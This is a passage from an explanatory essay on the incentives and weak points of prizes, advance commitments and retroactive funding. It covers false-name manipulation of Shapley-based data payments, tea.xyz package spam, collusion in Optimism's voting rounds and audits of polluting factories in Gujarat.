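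That large difference comes from comparing two vaccines that also differed in other ways. Campaigners had already persuaded many governments that pneumococcal disease was a priority, and WHO had strongly recommended the vaccine. Gavi also spent $3.3 billion on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020, in addition to the donors' fund. The final evaluators found that national decision-makers knew little about the commitment and didn't cite its long-term prices as a main reason for adopting the vaccine. But they thought the commitment had probably increased coverage, though not in the way its designers had expected.

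Critics also think the donors paid too much. MSF argues that the designers knew too little about manufacturing costs and could have attracted the companies with a lower price. Kremer and colleagues reply that wasting some money on a slightly high price is better than setting it too low and perhaps leaving children without a vaccine. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better choice than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. But they concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90.

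The commitment probably brought more vaccine to poor countries sooner. It is weak evidence that a reward can draw in unknown solvers, because most of the money went to two large companies whose vaccines were nearly ready. Kremer and colleagues think a more distant target might do more good, but politicians prefer quick successes, and companies with products close to market have more reason to lobby.

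Gavi's contracts with the manufacturers run until 2029. According to Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026), 67% of the world's one-year-olds had received three doses in 2024, but only nine low- and middle-income countries were using the cheapest vaccine.

Funders have kept using the method. In June 2026 Frontier, a group of companies that buy carbon removal, committed more than $900 million in new funding (Carbon Pulse, *Frontier launches more than $900 mln in new CDR funding*, 2026).

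### When the target is too narrow

A target has to be precise enough to check, so it may leave out things that matter. Kremer discusses a $1 million prize that the Rockefeller Foundation offered for a gonorrhoea and chlamydia test that would be practical in developing countries. A prize like this doesn't allow trade-offs, so a test that narrowly missed one requirement would win nothing, even if it far exceeded all the others.

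Netflix had a similar problem. A team reached the 10% target in 2009, but Netflix never used the full winning system, because the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

One remedy is to make part of the reward depend on customers buying the product. Countries had to pay a share of the pneumococcal vaccine's price, and Kremer and colleagues explain that such payments stop donors from spending money on a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. They add that this requirement matters most for distant targets, where it is hard to write a good specification in advance. But even a small charge can delay a country in getting a product it needs.

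### Paying for progress and for help

Prizes also tend to underpay upstream contributors. Suppose a funder offers $12,000 for the first application that does a certain job, and application B wins by building on A, a free software tool. B's builder gets the full $12,000, and A's maker gets nothing unless B's builder chooses to share, even though A's Shapley share would be $8,000.

Progress prizes pay for some of the earlier steps. Netflix offered $50,000 a year for the best result so far, and winners had to publish their methods so that other teams could build on them. Netflix used two methods from the first year's winning entry, so the smaller prize arguably bought more practical value than the final one.

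Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator works in a similar way. Donors have promised about $1.2 billion for African manufacturers that reach regulatory and supply milestones, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period*. Manufacturers can therefore receive some money before they have a long sales record. Gavi's *AVMA+ Addendum to Key Terms* would also allow some payments in advance, which would make the scheme partly a grant.

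However, to set milestones, a funder has to know something about how the problem might be solved, and the main reason for offering a prize was that it didn't know. Netflix avoided this difficulty by using the same measure of accuracy for the yearly prizes as for the final one. That only works when partial success is easy to measure, and it still pays nothing to someone who wrote a useful tool but never entered.

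Another design shares part of the reward with people who helped. In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $40,000 to the first team to find ten red balloons placed around the United States. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in under nine hours. It had promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited that person, $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, and so on. Since each payment was half the one before, the team could never owe more than $4,000 per balloon, however long the chain of recruiters was.

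A software prize could use the same rule. Out of $12,000, B's builder would keep $6,000, A's maker would get $3,000, and the rest would go to people further upstream. Everyone would know the terms before starting, and the funder wouldn't have to estimate what each group could have produced alone. But the halving is arbitrary, and it gives A's maker much less than the Shapley share. The rule also needs a reliable record of who helped whom. The balloon team had one because people signed up through their recruiters' links, whereas an application may rely on hundreds of libraries, some essential and some barely used. A funder could ask jurors to set the proportions, as Deep Funding does with its originality scores, but then people could again argue about the split after the result is known.

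## Whether copying or splitting work raises the payment

Another weakness of the balloon team's halving rule is that it pays people to invent helpers. Someone who found a balloon could have signed up a made-up friend, joined through the friend's link, and collected $3,000 instead of $2,000. The real recruiter, now one step further away, would have received $500 instead of $1,000.

False-name manipulation is gaming a payment scheme by appearing as several contributors, through copies, splits or extra identities. When the scheme divides a fixed sum, whatever the manipulator gains comes out of other people's shares.

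### Two suppliers and a copy

Suppose two suppliers have interchangeable data. Either dataset alone is worth 12 to the payer, and both together are also worth 12. Each supplier's Shapley value is 6. One of them then submits a copy under a new name. The payer now sees three interchangeable accounts and gives each 4, so the supplier who copied collects 8.

Under the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every group a contributor could join, the three accounts get 3 each. The cheat's two accounts total 6, the same as before, but the payer hands out only 9 of the 12.

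| Accounts the cheat uses | Cheat, Shapley | Honest supplier, Shapley | Cheat, Banzhaf | Honest supplier, Banzhaf | Total paid, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |

With Shapley values, each new account adds less to the cheat's total pay than the one before, and the total approaches 12, which is what the cheat's data would be worth if nobody else had any. With Banzhaf values, each account from the third onwards lowers the cheat's total pay. The honest supplier loses pay under both methods. Under Banzhaf, a supplier who wants to hurt a rival can halve the rival's pay with a single copy, at no cost. If the payer scales the Banzhaf values up so that they add to 12, each of the three accounts gets 4 and the cheat again gets 8.

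Splitting data can raise a supplier's payment as much as copying it can. Suppose instead that the two datasets are worth 12 together and nothing apart, so each supplier again gets 6. One supplier then divides its data between two accounts, and the payer needs all three accounts to get any value. Each account gets 4 by Shapley value, so the supplier who split its data gets 8. Every figure in the table also applies here, because each account still adds 12 to exactly one group.

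### Full payout, symmetry and false names

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use a split like this one to prove that no rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also guarantee that nobody gains by opening more accounts. The argument needs only two of Shapley's conditions. If the payer needs all three accounts equally, symmetry gives them equal shares, and full payout makes each share 4. So the conflict affects any rule that has both properties, and a payer has to give up one of three things:

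- Full payout. The Banzhaf value does this, and in both examples the cheat gains nothing.
- Symmetry. The payer could give all 12 to whichever account submitted first. Copies would earn nothing, but neither would an honest supplier who was a day late.
- Resistance to false names. The payer can keep the Shapley value and try to find out who is behind each account.

The third option needs evidence from outside the formula. Burnat and Davidson point out that the payer receives the same submissions whether one supplier runs two accounts or two independent suppliers happen to submit identical data.

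### Rules that resist copies

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out exactly which semivalues make copying unprofitable. They assume that contributions have diminishing returns and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original.

In one example, a contributor adds 3 alone, 2 on average when joining one other person, and 1 when joining two. The Shapley value weights the three figures equally, which gives 2. If the contributor makes one copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the combined payment for both versions rises to about 2.33. Only the version that joins first adds anything, and the first of two versions tends to join earlier, when fewer other people have joined and there is more left to add. The Banzhaf weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 with or without the copy, so the total stays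 at 2.

The general condition is that copying must not shift weight towards small groups. If w(c, k) is the weight on groups of c other contributors after someone has made k copies, a rule resists copying exactly when

w(0, 0) + … + w(p, 0) ≥ w(0, k) + … + w(p, k), for every group size p and every k.

The Shapley value fails this test, so Han and colleagues propose a "Robust Shapley value" that gives less weight to small groups. With the two interchangeable suppliers, making one copy would then lower the cheat's total from 6 to 4. But the honest supplier would get only 2, and the payer would hand out 6 of the 12.

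They also consider copies with small changes. If an altered copy adds at most ε to any group that already has another version, then making k of them earns at most (k + 1)ε more than making exact copies. This limits the gain from adding a little noise, but gives much less protection against a paraphrase or a synthetic example that noticeably improves the model. The payer may not want protection in that case, since the new version is worth something.

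Another approach is to charge for each account. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek, 2019) describes a market in which participants, such as hospitals, pool their data and each buy a model trained on all of it. Each hospital pays a fee based on how far a model trained only on its own data falls short of perfect accuracy, and gets back the part that covers any improvement it didn't receive. If a hospital opens a second account with copied data, that account has the same shortfall, so the hospital has to pay again, which cancels out its extra earnings.

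Their proof assumes that data become more useful as other parties join, the opposite of what Han and colleagues assume. The design also relies on every supplier being a customer. A programmer hoping for a retroactive reward isn't buying anything, so a funder would have to charge a flat fee per account. In the example with two interchangeable suppliers, the second account earns the cheat 2 and the third earns 1. A fee of 1.5 would stop the third account but not the second, and a fee high enough to stop the second would take more than a third of the honest supplier's 6.

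### Shell companies

Proposals for paying large data owners usually treat each owner's whole dataset as one contributor. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this invites a "shell company attack", in which an owner moves some of its data to a subsidiary.

Suppose two companies have two batches of data each. A model is worth 8 with one batch, 12 with two, 14 with three and 15 with all four. Each company's Shapley value is 7.5. If the second company moves one of its batches to a subsidiary, there are three contributors but no new data. The first company's value falls to 7, and the second company and its subsidiary get 4 each, or 8 together. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a contributor's total payment on average when the gains from extra data shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, a common pattern in machine learning.

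To prevent this, they require that an owner's payment not depend on how other people's data are divided into groups, a condition they call faithfulness. Only one rule satisfies both this condition and group versions of Shapley's original ones. Under that rule, the payer calculates the Shapley value of every record and adds up the values for each owner. In the example, each batch is worth 3.75, so each company gets 7.5 however many subsidiaries it sets up. Lee and colleagues also found a faster way to estimate an owner's total. The number of models it has to train grows roughly in proportion to the number of records. Estimating every record's value separately and adding up the results requires a number of models that grows roughly with the square of the number of records.

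The method assumes that the records are fixed. If the second company copied both of its batches, its total under this rule would rise from 7.5 to about 8.9. It could also split one long document into two, and there is no natural definition of how much text makes a record.

### Treating near-copies as one contribution

Burnat and Davidson's own method deals with copied content. It works like this:

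1. Compare all the submitted items, and link any two that are very similar or come from the same source.
2. Treat each set of linked items as one cluster, and keep a single version of anything that appears more than once.
3. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, of each cluster.
4. Divide each cluster's payment among the accounts that submitted something in it.

They call the results quotient semivalues. In their main test, eight suppliers each provided 60 examples for a simulated classification task, and one supplier cheated. The table shows the cheating supplier's total payment as a multiple of what it would have earned by behaving honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

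| Attack | Ordinary Shapley | Quotient, linking similar items | Quotient, knowing the true owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under a second name | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies under a second name | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data split among three names, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The method stops copying but doesn't prevent a clean split, because the separate parts don't resemble one another. A payer can detect such a split only with other evidence, such as account records, licences or identity checks.

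The altered copies in these tests were also easy to recognise because the researchers made them by adding a little random noise to the data. A thoroughly reworded document, or a new one that a language model wrote with the same content, might be different enough to form its own cluster and earn its own payment. Burnat and Davidson include paraphrases and synthetic versions in their definition of the attack, but their experiments don't show how well the method handles them.

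A similarity threshold can be too high or too low. On a scale where 1 means identical, a threshold of 0.90 stopped altered copies of both images and news articles, but 0.95 stopped only those of images. In the simulated task, a threshold of 0.85 wrongly linked honest suppliers to each other, so clean splits earned 1.84 times honest pay, compared with 1.60 times with no defence.

The last step can make copying profitable again. Suppose the two interchangeable suppliers and the copy form one cluster worth 12. If the three accounts share it equally, the cheat, who controls two of them, gets 8 again. Burnat and Davidson prefer to divide a cluster's payment according to how many distinct items each account contributed, but then someone has to decide who owns an item that several accounts submitted.

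In principle, a payer could combine the two methods by clustering the copies first and then adding up the Shapley values of each owner's clusters. The clustering would keep copies from raising the payment, and the addition would keep owners from gaining by moving data between subsidiaries. Clusters that contain data from several owners would still need a rule for dividing their value.

### Splitting a project before a vote

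Human voters can reward splitting even more than Shapley values do. The flat awards in Optimism's round 5 are an example. Writing from memory and without checking the figures, Open Source Observer's co-founder estimated that small projects received a median of 1% or 2% of their category's budget and large ones 3% to 5%. He concluded that a well-known large project would almost certainly do better by entering as five projects, which would together receive 5% to 10%.

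In the 2.8 million OP research category, a single entry with 4% would have received about 112,000 OP, while five entries with 1.5% each would together have received about 210,000 OP.

The recorded results fit this account. Cervone lists three teams that submitted their work in separate parts:

| Team | Round 3 award | Round 5 entries | Round 5 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nethermind | 248,000 OP | 2 | 438,000 OP |
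| libp2p | 298,000 OP | 4 | 384,000 OP |
| Upnode | 62,000 OP | 3 | 285,000 OP |

All three totals are higher than the largest award for a single entry, 235,000 OP. Protocol Guild, go-ethereum and Solidity each entered once, and their awards fell by at least half from round 3. The four libp2p entries averaged 96,000 OP, close to the round's median award of 93,000, so voters seem to have treated each as an ordinary project.

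This doesn't prove that splitting caused the increases, because some small projects that entered only once also received more than in round 3, and the two rounds had different budgets and rules. Splitting may not have been cheating, since the teams entered openly and a team that maintains four useful programs has a reasonable case for listing four. But a team deciding how to enter the next round would still conclude that it should split its work into several entries.

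The same thing can happen whenever awards rise more slowly than the work they reward. Under round 1's quadratic voting, 16 credits spent on one entry bought four votes, while the same credits spread over four entries bought eight. On the logarithmic scale that some of round 4's measures used, one application with 10,000 transactions scored 4, but ten with 1,000 each would have scored 30 in total. Round 3's quorum worked against splitting, because a quarter of a project might not have attracted the required 17 votes.

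When payment is strictly proportional to a measured quantity, splitting does not change the total. In Burnat and Davidson's tests, a payer who gave a fixed amount per example paid a supplier the same before and after a split. But the same payer gave a supplier who made copies 1.77 times as much, so proportional payment works only if nobody can easily inflate the quantity.

### The tea.xyz packages

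The company tea.xyz learned this on a very large scale. Max Howell, who created the popular software installer Homebrew and earned nothing from it, co-founded the company to pay people who write free software. Programmers share such software as packages through public registries such as npm, and a package can depend on others. *What happened to tea* (2026) explains that the company gave each package a score based on how many others depended on it, using a method adapted from the one Google used to rank web pages. Packages with higher scores were to earn more of the company's tokens.

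Publishing a new package is free, and making it depend on another takes one line. In February 2024 tea.xyz opened a trial in which participants earned points that were supposed to become tokens. People immediately began publishing empty packages that depended on one another. Some also tried to claim other people's projects by proposing to add a file containing their own payment details.

Several groups of security researchers have counted the fake packages, using different methods:

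- By April 2024 the company Sonatype had reported about 15,000.
- In August 2024 DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reported a much larger estimate from another company, Phylum. Of more than 890,000 new packages on npm in six months, between 613,000 and 667,000 were tea spam.
- Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics*, used a deliberately cautious test and found 71,710, equal to about 2% of the packages listed on npm. They checked a random 100 by hand and found no mistakes. Their figure is probably too low, since npm had already removed many of the packages.
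- AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes a search in October and November 2025 that found more than 150,000 in under three weeks.

These packages were crudely made. OpenSourceMalware describes a script that combined Indonesian names and foods into a package name, published the package and started again about every seven seconds, so one computer could publish about 12,000 a day. Somebody ran the script by hand from about a dozen accounts. *Another Round of TEA Protocol Spam Floods npm* (Burckhardt, 2025) found that it couldn't spread by itself, although some reports called it a worm. The packages did no direct damage to people's computers, but they cluttered npm and wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with tea.xyz.

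In its documents, the company described the two obvious attacks, giving one package a huge number of dependents and building long chains of packages, and promised to flag projects that exceeded secret limits. But when Swierzy and colleagues looked at the trial's highest-ranked projects, npm had already removed most of them or replaced them with a warning. Those with surviving records often had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week.

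In November 2025 tea.xyz stopped distributing rewards for the affected period and promised new rules against spam. It didn't launch its token on the open market until June 2026, so the prospect of a reward was enough to cause almost two years of spam.

The fakes also distorted other people's measurements. Swierzy and colleagues found that 532 of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents were fake. When they also counted indirect dependents, which rely on a package through other packages, none of the top 1,000 were fake. Genuine packages at the bottom of long dependency chains have so many indirect dependents that the spammers hadn't matched their totals.

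Other common measures are also easy to inflate. Free tools can download a package repeatedly to raise its download count. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, cost about €0.08 each from a seller whose fake accounts soon disappear, and €0.80 from one whose accounts last. Swierzy and colleagues recommend looking at a project's history, checking for mismatches such as many dependents but few downloads, and starting from a set of projects known to be genuine. A package then earns credit only if those projects use it, directly or indirectly.

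Deep Funding and Optimism's Arcturus start similarly, from selected projects or from applications with real activity. Under this design, a thousand empty packages that depend on one another earn nothing unless a genuine project uses one of them. This protects the payer well, but it may miss useful work that no recognised project has adopted yet.

### Prizes and certificates

A single prize for the first or best solution doesn't reward splitting or copying work, because half a solution wins nothing and a copy of the winning entry can't win again. Extra entries can still help a little if the judges' scores depend partly on luck. But copying can raise the payment if successful teams share the prize. In Halac and colleagues' hidden contest, two successful teams would each get $54,000 of the $108,000 prize, but a team that also entered its solution under a second name would get $72,000.

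The pneumococcal vaccine commitment paid in proportion to the number of doses a manufacturer promised to supply, so a company couldn't raise its payment by posing as two companies. It also had to deliver real vaccine, so it couldn't fake a second batch.

With impact certificates, buyers have to guard against copying and splitting themselves. A seller can issue overlapping certificates, or divide one project into ten and hope that buyers overvalue each part. Buyers risk their own money, so they have more reason to check than a voter handing out someone else's tokens. But they may plan to resell quickly to someone less careful, and a small buyer doesn't have the resources to search every blockchain for overlapping claims.

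Splitting can also strengthen a seller's bargaining position. If a payer requires every owner's signature and the owners share the money equally, an owner who transfers half of an essential tool to a second company they control collects two shares instead of one. The other owners can refuse to count the two holdings separately if they know about the common control.

### Cheap AI-written submissions

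Most of these defences rely on fakes being expensive or easy to recognise. The tea.xyz spammers mostly published templates and meaningless snippets, so researchers could find the spam by looking for repeated patterns. A language model can write a different, plausible program for every package, or reword a dataset until a similarity test no longer links it to the original.

Models can also make it profitable to send worthless reports to a scheme that checks claims one at a time. Suppose the scheme pays $500 for each useful report, and a worthless report has a 1% chance of fooling the reviewer. A worthless report then earns $5 on average, which isn't enough to justify an hour of writing. But if a model can write one for 10 cents, it pays to send as many as possible. At half an hour per report, reviewers would spend 50 hours on worthless reports for every $500 they paid out by mistake.

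Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding security flaws, work roughly this way. At the end of January 2026, the free software project curl closed its bounty to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports, many written with AI.

A less drastic answer is to require a deposit with each report, which the payer returns only if the report is useful. In the example, a $10 deposit would turn an average profit of almost $5 on a worthless report into a loss of about $5. The deposit would cost an honest reporter with an even chance of success only $5 on average, against an expected reward of $250. This works as long as reviewers can tell good reports from bad ones and reporters trust the payer to return the money.

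AI also helps people detect fakes. AWS found the 150,000 packages by combining fixed rules with AI, and it began flagging suspicious ones within days of turning the system on. Waiting for results also gives a retroactive funder some protection, because if the payment depends on whether anyone used the work, a cheat has to fake users as well as produce convincing text.

AI does much less to make verified identities easier to obtain. Swierzy and colleagues note that existing measures of a project's impact rely on nothing stronger than online accounts, which anybody can create, and that tying these accounts to real people would make cheating much harder. People could still cheat by borrowing or buying someone else's name, and the requirement would exclude contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

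## Who certifies the result

A payer who has verified a claimant's name knows who is claiming the reward, but not whether the work achieved anything. The evidence that costs the payer least often comes from people who gain if the work is judged a success. In self-certification, contributors report their own results, or choose or pay whoever checks them. Judges can also have a stake in the outcome, as when a voter in a funding round works for one of the projects.

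Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Reliable certification needs both accurate figures and a neutral judge who hasn't taken a bribe.

### When data owners run the tests

A formula can still allow favouritism, because somebody has to supply the numbers that go into it. In most experiments with Data Shapley, the researchers hold all the data and train every model themselves. Hospitals and banks often can't hand over their records, but they can train a model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. To calculate Shapley values, the payer then has to ask the owners to retrain the model using only some of their data, and can't easily check that they did.

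Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, show how an owner can exploit this. Suppose two hospitals have two batches of data each, and every batch adds 3 to the model's value. The full model is worth 12, and each hospital's share is 6. The first hospital then cheats in two of the tests:

- When the payer asks for a model trained on just one of its batches, it secretly uses both. The model scores 6 instead of 3, so a single batch looks twice as good as it is.
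- When the payer asks for one of its batches together with both of the other hospital's, it puts in corrupted data. The model scores 6 instead of 9, so the missing batch looks essential.

The formula now gives the cheat 8 and the honest hospital 4. The finished model is as good as before, because the cheating happens only in the extra tests. In general, an owner wants a high score when its data make up a larger share of the test group than of the full dataset, and a low score when they make up a smaller share.

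Zheng and colleagues tested the attack in three settings, each with three owners, one of whom cheated. The table shows how much the cheater's value rose.

| Method | Owners have different cases | Owners have different facts about each case | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Shapley | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 16% | 0% | 0% |
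| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large partly because the honest values were close to zero. The Banzhaf result is more worrying. That method made copying unprofitable for the two interchangeable suppliers, but here it gave a cheat up to four and a half times its honest value. The attacks can also harm payers who use the values to choose data. In one setting, a model trained on the two highest-valued batches was 89.9% accurate when everyone was honest and 83.5% accurate after the attack on Shapley values.

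Zheng and colleagues' method, Truth-Shapley, treats each owner's whole dataset as one contributor, then divides the owner's total value among its batches. In the example, the payer would need scores only for each hospital's data separately and for both together. A higher score in any test that includes an owner's data never lowers that owner's value, so the owner has no reason to sabotage the test. This guarantee assumes that owners believe their real data are the best they can provide.

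Treating each owner as one contributor also allows the shell company attack. Lee and colleagues prevented that attack by valuing every record separately and adding up the results, but the overvaluation attack exploits that kind of sum. A payer who holds all the data can safely use Lee and colleagues' method. A payer who has to rely on the owners' computers is better off with Truth-Shapley, but then needs to know which companies belong to the same owner.

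### Why a fair share isn't an honest price

Data owners can also lie about their costs. *From Fairness to Truthfulness* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025) studies a buyer that knows how much each dataset would improve its model but must ask the owners what it costs them to provide the data. The buyer uses their answers to decide how much data to take from each. The paper shows that paying owners by leave-one-out value or Shapley value gives them a reason to misreport their costs.

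Suppose a clinic and a hospital have interchangeable data, and either dataset is worth 12 to the buyer. Preparing the data would cost the clinic 3 and the hospital 5. If both are honest, the buyer uses the clinic's data.

Under leave-one-out, the clinic gets nothing because the hospital could have replaced it, so the clinic would do better to claim a cost so high that the buyer goes elsewhere. The Shapley value pays the clinic and the hospital 6 each, because either could have supplied the data. But if the clinic claims that its cost is 6, the buyer uses the hospital's data, and the clinic still gets 6 without preparing anything. The work then costs 5 instead of 3.

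The buyer can avoid this by choosing the seller who reports the lower cost and paying them what the other seller reported. The clinic then gets 5 whether it claims a cost of 1, 3 or 4. If it claims more than 5, it loses a profitable sale. Fan and colleagues adapt two standard rules that extend this idea to more complicated markets. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule pays each seller the amount by which its presence benefits everyone else. The Myerson rule makes the smallest payment that keeps sellers honest without leaving any of them at a loss. Both rules pay the clinic 5 here.

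However, the Shapley value was meant to divide everything that the contributors produced, and a price of 5 does that poorly. The hospital gets nothing for data that were just as good, and the payments fall far short of the 12 that the data are worth, because a price only has to be high enough for the right seller to take part.

Hidden costs matter less in retroactive funding because the contributors have already done the work. They still matter if the payer subtracts costs or earlier income before dividing the money. Optimism's "impact = profit" principle, for example, rewards teams for understating their earnings.

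### Evidence and bribery in Optimism's rounds

In Optimism's round 3, any project could apply and report its own measures of success. Voters did a light review to remove spam but otherwise left these reports as they were. Open Source Observer found that the measures weren't comparable and that voters struggled to tell weak projects from good ones that few people had heard of.

Even an honest team can choose the figure that makes it look best, so this doesn't show that anyone lied. But when voters can't rely on the evidence, reputation matters more, and so does the kind of campaigning that the 17-vote quorum encouraged. Round 4's common measures made projects easier to compare, but only work that leaves records on a blockchain could qualify.

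Some voters have a stake in the result, and better evidence doesn't change that. Optimism relies partly on voters to report their own conflicts of interest and abstain. For round 5, it also set up a process for reporting bribery. Under the policy in Optimism's *Retro Funding 6*, the Optimism Foundation, which helps run the programme, must publish a summary of the incident and the penalty it proposes. The Citizens' House then has a week to veto the penalty, and a veto ends the case. This stops the Foundation from punishing a voter on its own authority, but it also lets the voters protect one of their own. One commenter suggested a dedicated anti-bribery committee instead.

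### Voting rules that don't reward lying

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Briman and colleagues count a voter as gaining when the final split moves closer to the one the voter really wants. None of the rules from Optimism's first four rounds is strategyproof by this measure.

In an example adapted from theirs, three voters each divide 100 tokens among projects X, Y and Z.

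| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's real view | 57 | 24 | 19 |
| Voter 2 | 39 | 48 | 13 |
| Voter 3 | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Median | 44 | 24 | 19 |
| Median, scaled up to 100 | 50.6 | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| The same rule if voter 1 claims 60, 20, 20 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Proposed rule, whichever way voter 1 votes | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The medians add up to only 87, so the organisers have to scale them up. Voter 1 increases X's share of the total by slightly lowering Y's median. The combined distance between the result and voter 1's real view falls from about 13 points to under 10.

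The proposed rule, called Majoritarian Phantoms, avoids scaling by adding artificial voters, in this case four. Each gives the same amount to every project, starting at zero. A computer raises their votes one after another until the medians of all the votes, real and artificial, add up to 100. Voter 1 can't improve the result by lying, and neither can any other voter when there are more than two projects. But removing the reward for lying doesn't necessarily make the result better. Here it is 26 points from voter 1's real view, which is worse for that voter than the old rule with an honest vote.

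A simpler alternative is to pay the medians without scaling them. *Making Optimism Retro Funding Strategyproof*, from Briman and colleagues' research group GovXS, shows that this would also be strategyproof. But the payer couldn't set the total budget in advance. With the real votes from round 4, this rule would have paid out 9.15 million OP instead of 10 million.

### Testing the rules against bribery and collusion

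Briman and colleagues counted how many tokens a briber would have to get voters to move on their ballots to raise one project's funding by between 1% and 30%. The count doesn't show how much money the voters would want in return. They also measured how far one voter could shift the result and how many voters someone would have to add or remove.

In simulations using a simplified version of the round 4 votes, Majoritarian Phantoms beat the four old rules on these tests. On other qualities, its advantage over the median rules was often small and not statistically significant. It came third, behind quadratic voting and the mean, in matching the "ground truth", the shared opinion from which the researchers had generated artificial ballots. That test therefore does not measure which rule best rewards useful projects.

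GovXS's *Securing Retro Funding Against Malicious Behavior* reports that someone who knew how everyone would vote in round 4 could have raised a favoured project's funding by 30% by persuading ten of the 108 voters to abstain. It also reports that, without round 4's cap on awards, one dishonest voter could have extracted more than 1.47 million OP. Most of that sum may be what the project would have received anyway, because GovXS's other analysis of the same votes gave the top project about 1.46 million OP under a scaled median with no attack.

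*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines collusion between voters. Under quadratic voting, two voters with different favourites can both gain by trading support. If each gives 100 tokens to their own favourite, each project scores 10, the square root of 100. If each gives 50 tokens to both projects, each project scores about 14.1, twice the square root of 50, which is 41% higher.

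Mean and median rules that ignore blank votes have a different weakness. Opponents of a project can lower its result by voting to give it a tiny amount instead of leaving it blank. A median can fall especially far when the votes form two distant groups, because one extra low vote can move it from the high group to the low one.

Yu and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. They scored each attack by how much it changed the projects' shares, with 0 meaning no change. Collusion by projects scored about 0.25 under quadratic voting and over 9,000 under both the mean and the median. They therefore recommend quadratic voting, and changing the voters often to make deals harder to keep.

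The gap is too large to take at face value. A score of about 9,000 is roughly what would result if one project took half of all the money, which under a mean rule would require control of about half the votes. In the paper's formulas, honest voters keep their original votes in the attack on quadratic voting, but in the attacks on the mean and median, every vote outside the colluding group shrinks to a tiny amount. The simulation seems to have compared a small colluding group with a very large one, which would explain the gap.

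Still, GovXS found in different simulations that quadratic voting was the hardest of the four old rules to manipulate. But quadratic voting produced awards that differed little between projects in round 1, and it rewards projects for splitting their entries.

Optimism paid for much of this research. The Optimism Foundation partly funded Yu and colleagues' study. It also gave GovXS a grant with a baseline of 9,000 OP, according to GovXS's *Optimism Retro Funding*, and invited successful teams to apply for more in round 6. GovXS applied, and the blog post *Safeguarding Optimism Retro Funding* asked people to vote for it, so the team was seeking money from voters in the system it was evaluating.

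The funding didn't stop either team from finding faults in the rules. But GovXS had a reason to make those faults sound important. Its forum post announced "major flaws", while the academic paper concedes that the practical gains from its preferred rule may be incremental.

Even a strategyproof rule wouldn't remove conflicts of interest. It encourages voters to report their true preferences, but some voters may prefer to enrich their own projects. GovXS found that none of the rules it tested could stop a group of voters from gaining by jointly misreporting their preferences.

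### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid checkers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Formal safeguards required auditors to get a new certificate every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Auditors could also lose their certificates for false reports.

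*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards weren't working. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Many reports put pollution just below the legal limit.

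With the state's regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the regulator changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers measured the pollution again in a random 20% of cases, without warning and usually within a few weeks.
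4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. The reforms cut this by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one. So the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

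The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Better audits would probably have achieved less if nobody had been ready to act on them.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also give good reasons to keep the parts together. An auditor can pocket a higher fee if nobody checks the work. Re-checks do little if factories can still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit.

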